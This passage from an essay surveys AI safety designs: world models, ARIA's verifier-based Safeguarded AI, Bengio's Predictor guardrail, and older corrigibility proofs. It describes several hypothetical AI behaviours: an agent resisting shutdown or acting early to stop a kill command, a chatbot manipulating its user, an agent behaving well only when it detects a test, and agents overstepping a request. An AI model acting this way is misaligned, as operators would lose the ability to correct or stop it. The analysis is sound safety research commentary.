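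LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now builds world models at a new company, AMI Labs. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that the company has $1.03 billion in funding and that, according to preprints from LeCun's circle, current models of this type are still brittle. LeCun's case for world models is largely about ability, since he considers large language models a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026).

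This architecture would let designers edit the objective again, but it would bring back the planner's incentive to resist shutdown unless some term in the cost removes it. LeCun's world models also predict abstract representations instead of readable descriptions, so a guardrail about people or files would depend on a learned translation between those representations and such concepts.

Guaranteed safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, places three explicit parts outside the agent: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the agent's output meets the specification according to the model. The agent itself can be a neural network that nobody understands.

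Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the Safeguarded AI program to develop the idea. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part that would have trained specialized AI systems. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that they would probably gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. The program moved the £18 million for this work to verification tools. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that a timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind such verifiers had become less likely.

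The program now starts with cybersecurity, where formal verification has already worked. In an earlier American project, a small operating-system core called seL4 withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The aim has shifted toward proofs about the software that AI writes. Such proofs don't require a modular agent, but they don't show how the agent will treat its operators. Ammann lists as an open question whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

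Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI separates prediction from action. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a network called the Predictor, which estimates the probability that statements are true. Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. The training data label most documents as claims somebody made, so that the network learns to explain people's goals without adopting them.

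Ordinary code that people can audit then uses the Predictor to decide what to do. In the example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the code first obtains the Predictor's estimates of the benefits and harms. The code blocks an action if it raises the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold, compared with doing nothing. If the probability of harm is 1% without the action and 5% with it, the log-odds rise by about 1.65, so a threshold of 1 would block the action.

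The main theorem of Bengio and colleagues puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. To get serious harm past the guardrail, a Predictor would have to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such Predictors are very rare to begin with and that training does not favor them. The theorem assumes both points. It doesn't cover misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The procedure for labeling the data exists only as a list of requirements. LawZero (2026), Bengio's nonprofit, announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components, so the system is still under construction.

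A Predictor with no goals would have no reason to resist shutdown, but the shutdown problem would remain for any agent whose actions the Predictor checks.

As far as the public record shows, nobody has compared these designs with leading language-model agents on the same tasks, but the agents appear to be much more capable. Ammann cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. ARIA's decision to rely on general models instead of training its own also suggests that specialized designs would be hard to make as capable.

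### What the old guarantees took for granted

Losing a guarantee matters less if nobody could have met its conditions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people can't write down their utility function correctly, but most of the older techniques need someone to write a goal, a penalty or a causal graph without serious gaps. Holtman's penalty, for example, had a gap that allowed an unstoppable engine production line. Researchers also tested these methods in gridworlds and toy factories with rules simple enough for a program to predict outcomes exactly, which isn't possible in an office or a hospital.

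Language models can infer conditions that a user leaves unstated, which explicitly written utility functions could not. A user who asks an assistant to free up space on a shared drive doesn't add that colleagues still need their files. A designer would struggle to define "need" in a utility function, but a current model usually understands the request, though it sometimes does more than the user asked.

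Language models could also help with corrigibility, because they can often judge whether an operator has understood a request for approval, which no formula in the older work could do. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm for human control that relies on vigilance and caution, and they acknowledge that using it depends on whether anyone can approximate such value-laden concepts.

However, an agent can understand people without leaving them in control. Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown aligned if it stops whenever continuing would leave the person worse off than stopping, whether or not the person asks it to stop. In their chatbot example, one agent manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user says, but still counts as shutdown aligned because the result matches what the user really wanted. An end-to-end agent could meet this standard and still give people no reliable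 way to correct it.

Direct testing is the other large gain. Researchers can interrupt a working language-model agent thousands of times in realistic tasks, and the results include errors that a proof assumes away. No theorem would have predicted that Fable 5 would ignore so many unsigned requests while obeying signed ones. For common failures like this, tests have been more useful than proofs. A proof would be more useful for rare catastrophes, or for an agent that behaves well only when it recognizes a test, provided the proof's assumptions held for that agent.

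Developers can also recover some of the benefits of separate modules by building safeguards into the software around the network. A command that kills the agent's process works without the agent's cooperation, and engineers could formally verify the code that carries it out. But the agent could still act earlier to prevent anyone from giving the command. Designers could look for a motive to do so in a modular planner's objective and predictions, whereas in an end-to-end agent they have to infer it from behavior and partial readings of the network.
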